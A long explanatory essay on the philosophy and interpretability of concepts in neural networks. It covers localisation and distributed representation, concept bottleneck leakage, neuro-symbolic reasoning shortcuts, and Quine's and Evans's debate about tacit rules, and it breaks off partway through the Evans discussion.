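# When a neural network can be said to use a concept tacitly: localisation, consistency and meaning

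## Symbols, neural networks and the question of which concepts a network uses

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements, and the strengths of the connections between them determine what it does. The people who build a network supply examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths a little at a time until the outputs are close enough to the right ones. Networks trained this way now recognise animals in photographs, translate between languages and answer questions about geography. People readily say that such a network has the concept of a cat or knows what a capital city is, just as they would say of each other. These descriptions may be true even though nobody wrote the concepts into the network, but they need an account of what would make them true. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about that since the 1980s.

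### Symbols and concepts

For an older kind of AI program the matter is simple. In a symbolic program the programmer picks a token, for instance CAT, and writes rules that operate on it:

1. If x has pointy ears and whiskers, then x is a CAT.
2. If x is a CAT, then x is an ANIMAL.
3. If x is a CAT and x is hungry, then x will eat fish.

The same token appears in all three rules. Anyone with the source code can search for it, list every place it occurs, and work out what the program would do without it. Programs of this sort dominated AI from roughly 1965 to the early 1990s, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). One well-known case is Cyc, an expert system with a large store of hand-written knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives Cyc as an example of a system with explicit knowledge of rules, and separately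 describes how explicit knowledge would work in a simple question-answering program. When a user asked for the capital of France, the program would retrieve a stored statement that Paris is the capital of France, and would output "Paris" because of that statement.

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) defines a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to some concept. The English word "house" and the Portuguese word "casa" are thus two symbols for one concept. The paper defines a concept broadly, as any object, collection of objects or abstract idea that an intelligent agent can learn and represent, so a particular hockey puck and justice both count. Asking which concepts a network uses requires a narrower definition, in which a concept is a reusable constituent of thoughts or rules that applies to things in the world. The concept of a capital city, for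 instance, is a constituent both of the thought that Paris is the capital of France and of the thought that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it applies to some cities and not to others. Because a concept must be reusable, an internal state that occurred only once, for one photograph, would hardly count as one.

Theories of concepts differ in ways that affect what one should expect to find inside a network. On the oldest view, a concept has a definition, a set of conditions that everything falling under it meets and nothing else does. Definitions of everyday concepts tend to have counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example that if a tiger is a large black and orange feline, then an albino tiger is not a tiger. Many philosophers and psychologists have therefore turned to looser accounts, on which things belong to a category because they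 resemble a prototype or share a family resemblance with its other members. Suppose a researcher finds a state in a network that is strong for a tabby and weak for a hairless sphynx. Someone who holds the definitional view may take this as a sign that the network lacks the concept of a cat, since a sphynx is as much a cat as a tabby is. Someone who holds the prototype view would expect roughly this pattern in a network that has the concept.

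### How a network computes

The elements of a network are its units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the unit's activation is then

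a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Hidden units lie between the inputs and the outputs. A small task shows why a network needs them. The network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest type, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 when it is not, cannot do this. The unit must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be positive. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Therefore w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

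Two hidden units remove the difficulty. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give a network with these weights:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Hidden units (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The middle column holds the activation vectors of the hidden layer, which list how active each unit in the layer is for a given input. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the vector (1, 0), so every later step of the calculation must treat them alike. In a very modest way, this vector functions as the concept "exactly one", although no line of the calculation contains such a term. Both values are needed to identify the right cases, because the first unit is also active when both inputs are on,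 and the second is at zero for three of the four inputs.

Jurafsky and Martin chose these weights by hand to make the example work. In practice an algorithm, usually backpropagation, finds them. To train a network that sorts photographs into two classes, researchers give it an input unit for the brightness of each pixel and an output unit for each class, and start with random weights. They then present a photograph and compare the outputs with the correct label, and the algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the outputs closer to that label. After many repetitions the network may classify the training photographs correctly, and often new ones too. The labels specify only the correct outputs, not what any hidden unit should stand for.

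A large language model is a network of this kind that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "all" might get 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector that roughly represents its meaning, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Some layers combine information from different positions in the text, and others are feedforward layers, which work much like the small network above. The models have from under a billion to many trillions of weights and biases. Training begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text, then uses examples of instructions and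 good responses, human preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

### Local and distributed representation

If a network does represent cats, the representation may be local or distributed. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. The standard example is the "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires when and only when its owner thinks of their grandmother. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each thing, and each of those units also helps represent many other things. Silver and Mitchell assume that deep networks encode concepts in a distributed way, and they give the example of a network that represents "airplane" as a vector of 300 numbers.

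Training often produces distributed representations without anyone aiming for them. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce written English, came to treat vowels and consonants differently. Researchers who analysed it found a characteristic pattern of activity for each, spread across all the hidden units, and no single unit for vowels or for consonants.

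Distribution does not, however, reliably distinguish networks from symbolic programs. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, symbolic models have also represented a concept as a bundle of features, with the same feature serving in many bundles. Trained networks are also sometimes fairly local. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and then disabled the units one at a time. Some units had narrow functions, and disabling a more local unit did more severe and more specific damage. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed defining distribution by superposition, meaning that the same units or weights represent different items, and superposition comes in degrees. How local a network is must therefore be determined case by case. A firmer difference is that the programmer wrote CAT into the symbolic program, whereas any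 counterpart of CAT in the network is a product of training that somebody has to discover.

Silver and Mitchell grant that the pattern for a concept may vary with context, so that the pattern for a tomato might depend on whether one means to eat it or throw it. They nevertheless stipulate that the pattern for the concept in isolation is the representation, and that the variants result from further computation on it. This is harmless as a convention, but it does not establish that a trained network contains one such core pattern for each concept.

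### Three grades of attribution

Budding, building on work by the philosopher Martin Davies, distinguishes three things one might mean by crediting a system with a rule. The weakest is that the system's outputs conform to the rule. The strongest is that the system represents the rule explicitly, as in Cyc, where the rule is stored and the program looks it up. Tacit knowledge lies between these two. The rule is not written down anywhere in the system, but an internal structure corresponds to it and guides the system's behaviour.

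The same grades apply to the concepts that make up rules. A system uses a concept tacitly when its behaviour depends on an internal state that plays the role of the concept, though the concept is not explicitly written down anywhere. Budding sets aside the dispute over whether such a state counts as knowledge. Some philosophers conclude that it does not, because a person can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to formulate it.

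Conformity is too weak to support talk of concepts, and Budding has a simple example to show why. A network sorts photographs of cats and dogs and gets all of them right. Its behaviour conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog. It conforms equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog, provided that the two features always go together in the photographs. (Real dogs often have pointy ears, so a real collection would need some selecting.)

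A little algebra shows how complete the tie is. Let e be 1 for pointy ears and 0 for floppy ones, let p be 1 for slitted pupils and 0 for round ones, and let an output of 1 mean "cat". Every training photograph has either e = p = 1 or e = p = 0. A unit that computes

output = ue + vp

is right about all of them whenever the weights u and v add up to 1. With u = 1 and v = 0 the output depends on the ears alone. With u = 0 and v = 1 it depends on the pupils alone, and with both weights at one half it depends on each equally, so that neither rule describes the unit properly. On the training photographs all these units give identical outputs and make no errors. Backpropagation adjusts weights in response to error, so it has nothing left to correct in any of them. More photographs of the same sort would not help either, since each adds one more case on which the candidates agree.

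The units would give different outputs for an unusual animal. For a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, the ears unit outputs 0, the pupils unit outputs 1 and the mixed unit outputs one half. Budding accepts that such a test distinguishes the two rules, but only as descriptions of behaviour. If the answer is "dog", "it goes by the ears" is the better summary of what the network does, but it leaves open why the network does it. The network might have one internal state for pointy ears on which every answer of "cat" depends, or it might have a separate mechanism for each breed, with nothing in common between them. The outputs could be the same in both cases. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar worry in 1970 about speakers of a language, whose sentences fit many different sets of grammatical rules.

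The distinction between tacit and explicit is less clear than the one between tacit use and conformity. Budding offers two ways to separate tacit from explicit. On the first, a rule is tacit if an observer can find it only through a good deal of interpretation. On the second, a rule is tacit only if the structure that guides the behaviour cannot be described in meaningful terms, even in principle. If researchers locate a grammatical rule in a language model after months of work, the model's grasp of the rule is tacit by the first standard and explicit by the second. The first standard is more useful for questions about what present networks contain, because it leaves open what the interpretation will find.

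To say that a network uses a concept tacitly is to make a claim about what is inside it, and three conditions recur in proposals for what must be there. Localisation requires that the concept correspond to an identifiable part of the network, such as a unit, a direction in the space of activation vectors, a layer or a circuit of connected units. Representational consistency requires that the same state, or the same kind of state, represent the concept whenever the concept is involved. Causal use requires that the network's behaviour depend on that state. The token CAT in a symbolic program meets all three conditions almost trivially. In a network, each condition needs its own evidence, and one can hold without the others, since a state might be stable and easy to find but have no effect on the output. Davies worked out a strict version of these conditions in 1990 and doubted that networks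 with distributed representations could meet it, partly because an accurate description of a network uses finer features than the concepts people use for its task, which Paul Smolensky called the dimension shift.

The answer matters to anyone who explains or corrects a model by naming its concepts. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in the training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the usual tests had not exposed the fault. The explanation "it recognises horses" matched the scores but was false, and anyone who relied on it would have expected the classifier to work on pictures without the watermark. Similarly, repeated stereotypes in its training text might lead a language model to treat being male as a characteristic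 of doctors. To remove that association inside the model, an engineer needs to know where it is and what else depends on it.

Researchers who look for concepts inside networks rely largely on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept, such as pointy ears, from a network's activation vectors. An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. In the cat-and-dog network, a researcher could set a supposed pointy-ears state to zero and check whether the output is still "cat".

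## Why a network's inner units have no meaning assigned in advance

A programmer who writes the token CAT into a rule decides what it stands for. The token then has a priori semantic content, a meaning that somebody assigned to it before the system ran or learned anything. Some parts of a network have such content too. Whoever sets up the network for cats and dogs decides that one input unit stands for the brightness of the top left pixel and that one output unit stands for "cat". But nobody decides what the hidden units stand for, even during training, as Smolensky observed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988).

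Hidden units may still have meanings even though nobody assigned them. Nobody assigned meanings to human neurons either, and people have concepts. But the network's design does not specify what, if anything, its hidden units mean, so an engineer needs some other reason to interpret one state as "cat" and another as "dog".

### What a label on a node does

In the 1980s researchers often drew networks as diagrams with a word beside each node, a node being a unit or a group of units. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), warned readers not to mistake these words for parts of the machine. They compared two devices that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The other is a classical machine with a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape,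 the machine writes P. Erase the labels from the network and it goes through the same states as before, because the labels play no causal part in its operation. On the tape, by contrast, the expression "A&B" is the very thing that the mechanism responds to, and it contains "A" as a part. (The comparison belongs to a larger argument of theirs, about whether networks can explain the systematic structure of thought.)

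Labelling a unit "pointy ears" by hand is no evidence that the unit has anything to do with ears. That depends on which inputs activate the unit and how its activity affects the output, and both would be the same if the label were "cold weather".

Labels can still affect how a network is built. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that designers do wire networks to respect the labels, and they cite a theorem-proving network by Ballard for which a mechanical procedure turns a set of labels into a finished set of connections. Those labels affect how the network is built but not how it runs, and they are a fair guide to what the nodes do only because the wiring fits them. When a network learns its weights from examples, people usually label the nodes after training, and nothing guarantees that the labels fit.

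The contrast with symbolic programs is easy to overstate. If someone replaces CAT with G0047 throughout the three rules about cats, the program runs exactly as before. If they replace it only in the first rule, hungry cats no longer get any fish, because the third rule still requires CAT. So the program depends on which tokens match, and the English word helps only the human reader. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that the tokens of a classical machine take part in its operation, but that doesn't explain why CAT is about cats.

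The meaning of a symbolic program's tokens therefore needs explaining too. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey revised in August 2026, describes it as the problem of connecting low-level perceptual data with high-level, abstract concepts. A program with no camera has no such connection. Its token CAT is about cats because the programmer and the users take it to be, so its a priori content comes from them. The states of a network trained on photographs may be somewhat better grounded, since they at least depend on how cats look. They may also depend on something else in the pictures, as happened with the watermark on the horse pictures.

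### Smolensky's two levels

Smolensky built a theory of cognition on the observation that hidden units lack ordinary labels. In what he called the symbolic paradigm, a model of a mental process manipulates symbols that refer to the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. He called the level of these concepts the conceptual level. Below it is the subconceptual level, which contains only units, their activities and their connections. He called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol, because many such activities together represent what a symbolic model would represent with one symbol. Similarly, a single step in a symbolic program, such as fetching an item from memory, corresponds to a great many small numerical steps.

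Smolensky rejected the proposal that each unit has the meaning of a word and the connections reflect how closely the words are associated, because such a network would have too little computing power. A symbolic program combines simple meanings with complex operations: CAT just means cat, but the rules can do almost anything with it. A unit can do very little. If its meaning were also simple, activity would merely spread from word to associated word, which might explain how quickly people name a word but not how they answer a question or judge a sentence grammatical. Since the operations are simple, the meanings have to be complicated, so Smolensky proposed that the representations of conscious concepts are distributed.

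The exact laws of such a network describe its units and weights. A description in terms of concepts is still possible, but according to Smolensky it will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. An exact explanation requires a change of vocabulary as well as scale, and this change is the dimension shift. His example was a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tenses. People describe the task with words like "go" and "went", but the network represented each verb as a large pattern over fine phonetic features, one of which was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky compared the shift to the way physicists explain the laws of heat by the motion of molecules.

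Pylyshyn suggested in 1984 that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this with a set of imagined features, which can be written as ones and zeros.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
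| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee in a cup, which is why it includes the porcelain and the curved sides. Starting with a can with coffee, a man with coffee or a tree with coffee would have left something quite different after the subtraction, and the tree might not have left a liquid. Smolensky said that these remainders bear a family resemblance to one another, and that what they share lets the network treat coffee in much the same way across contexts. None of them is *the* pattern for coffee. In the network, context changes the internal make-up of the symbol, whereas in a symbolic program the context of COFFEE consists of the other symbols around it.

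Smolensky's coffee example is a thought experiment. He chose the features himself and conceded that they were coarser than the theory required. Because the list includes "brown liquid touching porcelain", the result was bound to vary with the container. He also said that he was formulating the position, not arguing for its scientific merits. The example establishes that a network could handle coffee competently without any single state that stands for it, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks work this way.

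Fodor and Pylyshyn objected instead that there is nothing distinctive about fine features. Symbolic theorists had long analysed words and speech sounds into features, and a subsymbol with a meaning is a representation like any other, only with less content. This seems right, and it limits what the dimension shift can show. A unit that responds to a rounded sound between a front one and a back one has a definite meaning, even though there is no everyday word for it.

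### Reading a meaning in afterwards

In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, István Berkeley looked for subsymbols in a trained network. Berkeley and colleagues had trained it on 576 short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", to report each argument's type and whether it was valid. The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. After training, the researchers froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again and recorded each hidden unit's activity. For many of the units, the values fell into separate bands. The researchers then checked which properties all the arguments in a band shared.

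Hidden unit 8 gave a very clean result. Its values formed three bands of 192 arguments each:

| Mean activation of unit 8 | What the arguments in the band share |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |

The number 0.11 has no inherent connection to "if … then", and nobody had designed a unit to detect connectives. Unit 3 was harder to describe. One of its bands contained 456 of the 576 arguments, and these had no feature in common. Its other bands corresponded to complicated mixtures of properties. Berkeley also reports that every valid argument of the "If A then B; A; therefore B" type produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units. When the researchers spelled out the properties behind that combination, the result was nearly the textbook rule of inference. It lacked only the clause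 requiring the conclusion to agree with the "then" part of the premise on whether it is negated. The training set contained no arguments that would have required the network to check this.

Unit 8 is awkward for the strong form of Smolensky's hypothesis, since a single unit has the meaning of an ordinary logical word. Berkeley concludes that symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed. But this is a favourable case, because the network's units had a bell-shaped activation function, the method of analysis was designed for such units, and the researchers had already encoded the connective on two input units. Unit 8 therefore recovered a distinction whose meaning had been assigned in advance at the input, whereas a network that takes photographs as input has no input unit for ears. The missing clause also shows that a meaning assigned to a unit afterwards holds relative to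 the examples used to interpret it.

### Three questions about meaning

People arguing over whether hidden units "really mean anything" often conflate three questions: what makes an internal state mean something, whether its meaning matches a concept that people have, and whether that match is exact or approximate.

A designer's decision may give a state its meaning, but Smolensky proposed an account that doesn't require a designer. On this account, an internal state represents the surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals when it is in that state in those surroundings. If the goal is prediction, the state is correct to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. But as Smolensky himself pointed out, success belongs to the system as a whole, so when a prediction fails, we generally cannot tell which state misrepresented what. The proposal therefore gives some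 content to the state of the whole network but does little to explain why unit 8 should mean "or".

Whether a unit has a meaning is a separate question from whether that meaning matches a human concept. The phonetic feature in the past-tense network has a meaning, though most English speakers have no concept for it, while anyone who has taken a logic class would recognise the meaning of unit 8. Having no word for a unit therefore doesn't show that it is meaningless.

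Exactness comes in degrees and can vary while the other answers stay the same. A state that is strong for nearly all cats and also for the occasional fox is still a plausible, if rough, candidate for the concept of a cat. Smolensky's coffee patterns match a human concept approximately and shift with the context. He doesn't consider this a defect, because approximate overlap between patterns plays the role in a network that identical tokens play in a program. The looseness is a disadvantage for someone who wants to formulate an exact rule about coffee and rely on it.

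### Giving the units their meanings before training

An engineer could assign meanings to the hidden units in advance. In 2020 Koh and colleagues proposed a design that does this, called the concept bottleneck model. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the set-up. Every training example has a class label and a list of yes-or-no concept labels. One model learns to predict the concepts from the input, and another learns to predict the class from the predicted concepts. For photographs of cats and dogs, somebody would mark each picture for pointy ears, slitted pupils and so on, and the second model would predict "cat" from the outputs of units trained to match those marks. Unlike the words on Fodor and Pylyshyn's diagrams, these labels affect the network, because an error in predicting "pointy ears" changes the weights during training.

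Even so, the units carry more information than their labels describe, an effect known as leakage. For example, suppose the concept unit gives each of four photographs a number between 0 and 1 for "pointy ears".

| Animal | Pointy ears? | Value of the concept unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | 0.95 |
| Cat | Yes | 0.95 |
| Dog | Yes | 0.85 |
| Dog | No | 0.05 |

When rounded to yes or no, the unit's output always matches whether the animal has pointy ears. But a classifier that receives the unrounded values can separate the cats from the dogs perfectly with a threshold of 0.9. The ears alone wouldn't be enough to do this, because one of the dogs has pointy ears. The difference between 0.95 and 0.85 therefore carries information about the animal's species, not its ears.

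*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives this a precise form. Write C for the true concept, Ĉ for the network's version of it and Y for the class, and let I stand for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the four photographs, knowing the true answer about the ears gives about 0.31 bits of information about the species, while the unit's unrounded value gives one bit, which is enough to determine the species. The same work uses the term inter-concept leakage for cases where the unit for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true labels would provide.

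*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a test for this. The researchers trained bottleneck models and measured how well each concept unit predicted the concepts it did *not* stand for. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a unit's value is higher for a random example with the concept than for a random one without it, so an unrelated unit should score about 0.5. Every unit was best at predicting its own concept, but it also scored above 0.6 for all the others. The problem was worse when the researchers left a concept out of the training labels, as the remaining units then predicted that concept with scores of about 0.75. The researchers also added a spare unit without a label, hoping it would represent the missing concept. Its score for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, which means that it represented the concept in some runs and not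 in others.

In the four-photograph case, rounding the values to yes or no stops the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* attributes the problem to unrounded, or "soft", labels, and reports that a model using them could classify well even when the concepts were uninformative about the class. Rounding does not help when the final classifier also receives unlabelled activations. Engineers have reason to include these, because a classifier confined to the labelled concepts can be substantially less accurate, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes. Training encourages leakage when the listed concepts are not enough for the task, because it favours any weights that let the missing information through.

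*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that even accurate concepts can leak, so accuracy scores do not expose the problem. Its test for leakage ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class. It then trains a simple classifier on only the weakest concept, then on the weakest two, and so on, and at each step compares performance using the learned concepts with performance using the true ones. A classifier that sees only nearly irrelevant concepts should do badly. If it does well on the learned versions, they contain information that belongs to other concepts. The leakage score is the average advantage of the learned concepts over the true ones, and a score of zero means the learned concepts never had an advantage.

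So assigning meanings in advance makes the "pointy ears" unit track pointy ears, but it doesn't prevent the unit from representing other things too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a decision by saying that the animal had pointy ears, because those other things may have influenced the decision.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic predictors avoid the expense of labelling every concept in every picture. A neural network (the concept extractor) turns an image into values for a set of named concepts, and a fixed layer of logical rules, written in advance, works out the answer from those values. The network is trained on the answers alone, on the assumption that the rules will force it to learn the right concepts. The concepts get their names from the rules, as in an ordinary symbolic program, but what the network learns may not match those names, though it is natural to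 assume that it will.

Marconato and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how a network can give accurate answers that comply with the rules while its concepts are wrong, which they call a reasoning shortcut. The car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose that its concept extractor switches on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, so training finds no error to correct, but it wrongly reports a red light when somebody is crossing the road. If the same extractor is used in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving towards them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) adds that shortcuts also make it harder for people to debug a system or to correct it by changing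 the value of a concept.

The smallest example uses the task that Minsky and Papert's single unit could not perform. The input is an image of two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1. The rule is XOR, so the answer is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Training supplies the answers but never says which bits are in the image. Consider a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

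| True bits | Correct answer | Bits as the network reads them | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

It gets every answer right despite getting every bit wrong. The table already contains every possible case, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

One can count how many such misreadings there are. Let α be the function that takes the true bits to the bits that the network reports, and let β be the rule. All the answers are right whenever

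β(α(g)) = β(g) for every pair of bits g in the training data.

If the network processes the two bits together, α can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 functions. To keep the answers right, it must map each equal pair to an equal pair (2 × 2 choices) and each unequal pair to an unequal pair (another 2 × 2). That leaves 16 functions, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts merge cases. For example, α may map both equal pairs to "0, 0" and both unequal pairs to "0, 1". The network has then learned the concepts "same" and "different" but no concept of a single bit.

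If the network must process each bit separately, with the same weights for both, it can apply only four functions to a bit: leave it unchanged, flip it, always report 0, or always report 1. The two constant functions fail because they make the answer 0 every time. Leaving both bits unchanged and flipping both give correct answers, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

Several kinds of extra supervision remove it:

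- Training on the sum of the bits instead of their XOR. The pair 0, 0 has the sum 0, but the swapped reading gives 2, so the swap now produces errors. This does depend on processing the bits separately. A network that takes both together could still exchange "0, 1" and "1, 0", which have the same sum.
- Labelling the concept itself. If the network treats all images of a 0 alike, one image marked "this is a 0" is enough to rule out the swap. When it processes the bits together, somebody may have to label every combination.
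- Changing the rule to one that the swap does not respect. With three bits in place of two, swapping all of them changes the XOR, since an odd number of changes alters the result. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that two training cases then suffice when the network handles the bits separately. From 0, 0, 0 giving the answer 0 it follows that the network reads 0 as 0, and from 0, 0, 1 giving the answer 1 it follows that it reads 1 as 1.

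Without separate processing, far more functions get every answer right on the three-bit task (4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536). *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) trained DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, on this task and found that it had learned the wrong concepts. The researchers then also required the network to reconstruct the input image from its concepts. It succeeded, but the concepts were still wrong. Reconstruction penalises a network for merging different inputs, because it then cannot reproduce each one, but not for keeping them distinct under the wrong names.

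Considered alone, the swapped network could be called mislabelled rather than mistaken about the bits, because it distinguishes 0 from 1 perfectly and exchanging the two names would correct it. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about labels again. The names do have effects once the network's outputs feed into rules that treat 0 and 1 differently, as they did in the ambulance. Renaming cannot fix a network that has merged its cases, because it has no separate states to rename. Marconato and colleagues therefore warn against the common practice of training without concept labels and matching the learned concepts to human ones afterwards. This works only if the network has already learned the right distinctions.

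Recent work has clarified when shortcuts arise and how little supervision may be needed to prevent them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A simple example is the swap in XOR. The paper also shows by counterexample that rules able to discriminate between the concepts are not always enough to prevent shortcuts, because several concepts can still change places in a longer cycle.

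Other researchers have studied addition, where a network sees images of two digits and training supplies only their sum. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that ordinary training has no mechanism for escaping a wrong choice that fits all the sums. This is the same problem as the tie between ears and pupils. The paper proposes giving the network one labelled image of each digit, so that a reading counts as correct only if the images resemble the labelled examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) had already used labelled examples as prototypes in this way. According to Marconato and colleagues, anchoring each concept to at least one labelled example can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every concept would, if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal space.

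Digits satisfy that condition fairly well, but it is harder to meet with street scenes. In the survey's comparison of remedies, prototypes and full concept labels each prevented all shortcuts on the benchmarks built from digits and simple shapes, but neither did on the driving benchmark. It is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in practical systems, though the survey lists many cases in which standard training produced them.

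All these systems have advantages over an ordinary network, because somebody has listed their concepts and fixed their rules. When the rules are learned along with the concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, more errors are possible, because a wrong concept and a wrong rule can compensate for each other. Labelling the concepts then helps, but the network may still learn the wrong rule. A language model starts with neither a list of concepts nor fixed rules. Marconato and colleagues think it likely that training on huge numbers of captioned images teaches a model to distinguish some elementary concepts, such as colour and shape, since the captions mention them in many combinations. They also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues, in which language models that had to produce both concepts and a program for solving a task produced badly grounded concepts but still scored well. Whether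 large models are subject to reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question, because the existing theory applies only to systems that have a separate layer of concepts to check.

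## The philosophical conditions for using a concept tacitly

A language model comes with no list of concepts, so the claim that it uses a particular concept needs a criterion that does not depend on anyone's labels. By 1970, philosophers of language were looking for such a criterion for people. English speakers follow grammatical rules that most of them could not state, and the linguist Noam Chomsky held that they know these rules tacitly. It was difficult to say what this knowledge amounts to beyond speaking correctly.

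### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The same sentences are grammatical under both. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, and of native speakers, because both describe it correctly. But a grammar guides speakers only if it helps cause their behaviour, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, and neither guides native speakers.

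For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Chomsky's tacit rules were meant to lie between merely fitting behaviour and guiding it, and Quine wanted to know what evidence could show that speakers tacitly follow one grammar rather than another that permits the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which strings are grammatical fit both grammars equally well. Asking speakers whether the real parts are AB and C does not help either, because linguists do not yet understand the question themselves and are still looking for a test that would give it a meaning.

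Quine allowed that talk of tacit rules could make sense, but he insisted that some observable difference favour one set of rules over another. He granted that speakers must have some general habit of building sentences, because nobody has learned every sentence separately. He also allowed that speakers might differ in which transformations or inferences they accept, and that such differences might favour one grammar. The example of the cat and dog photographs also requires an observable difference, since "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" both fit a perfect classifier.

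### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine using the example of a very small language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out this answer before criticising it. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John and F applies to bald things, then Fa means that John is bald.

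One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another is structured and has 21 axioms. Ten each give the reference of one name, ten each give the things one predicate applies to, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. The two theories give the same result for every sentence, so both fit anyone who understands all 100.

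Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a disposition. Speakers tacitly know that F applies to bald things if they have a disposition of the following kind, whatever name and object one puts in for n and x:

If someone tacitly knows that n refers to x and hears Fn, where F means "is bald", they will judge the utterance true if and only if x is bald.

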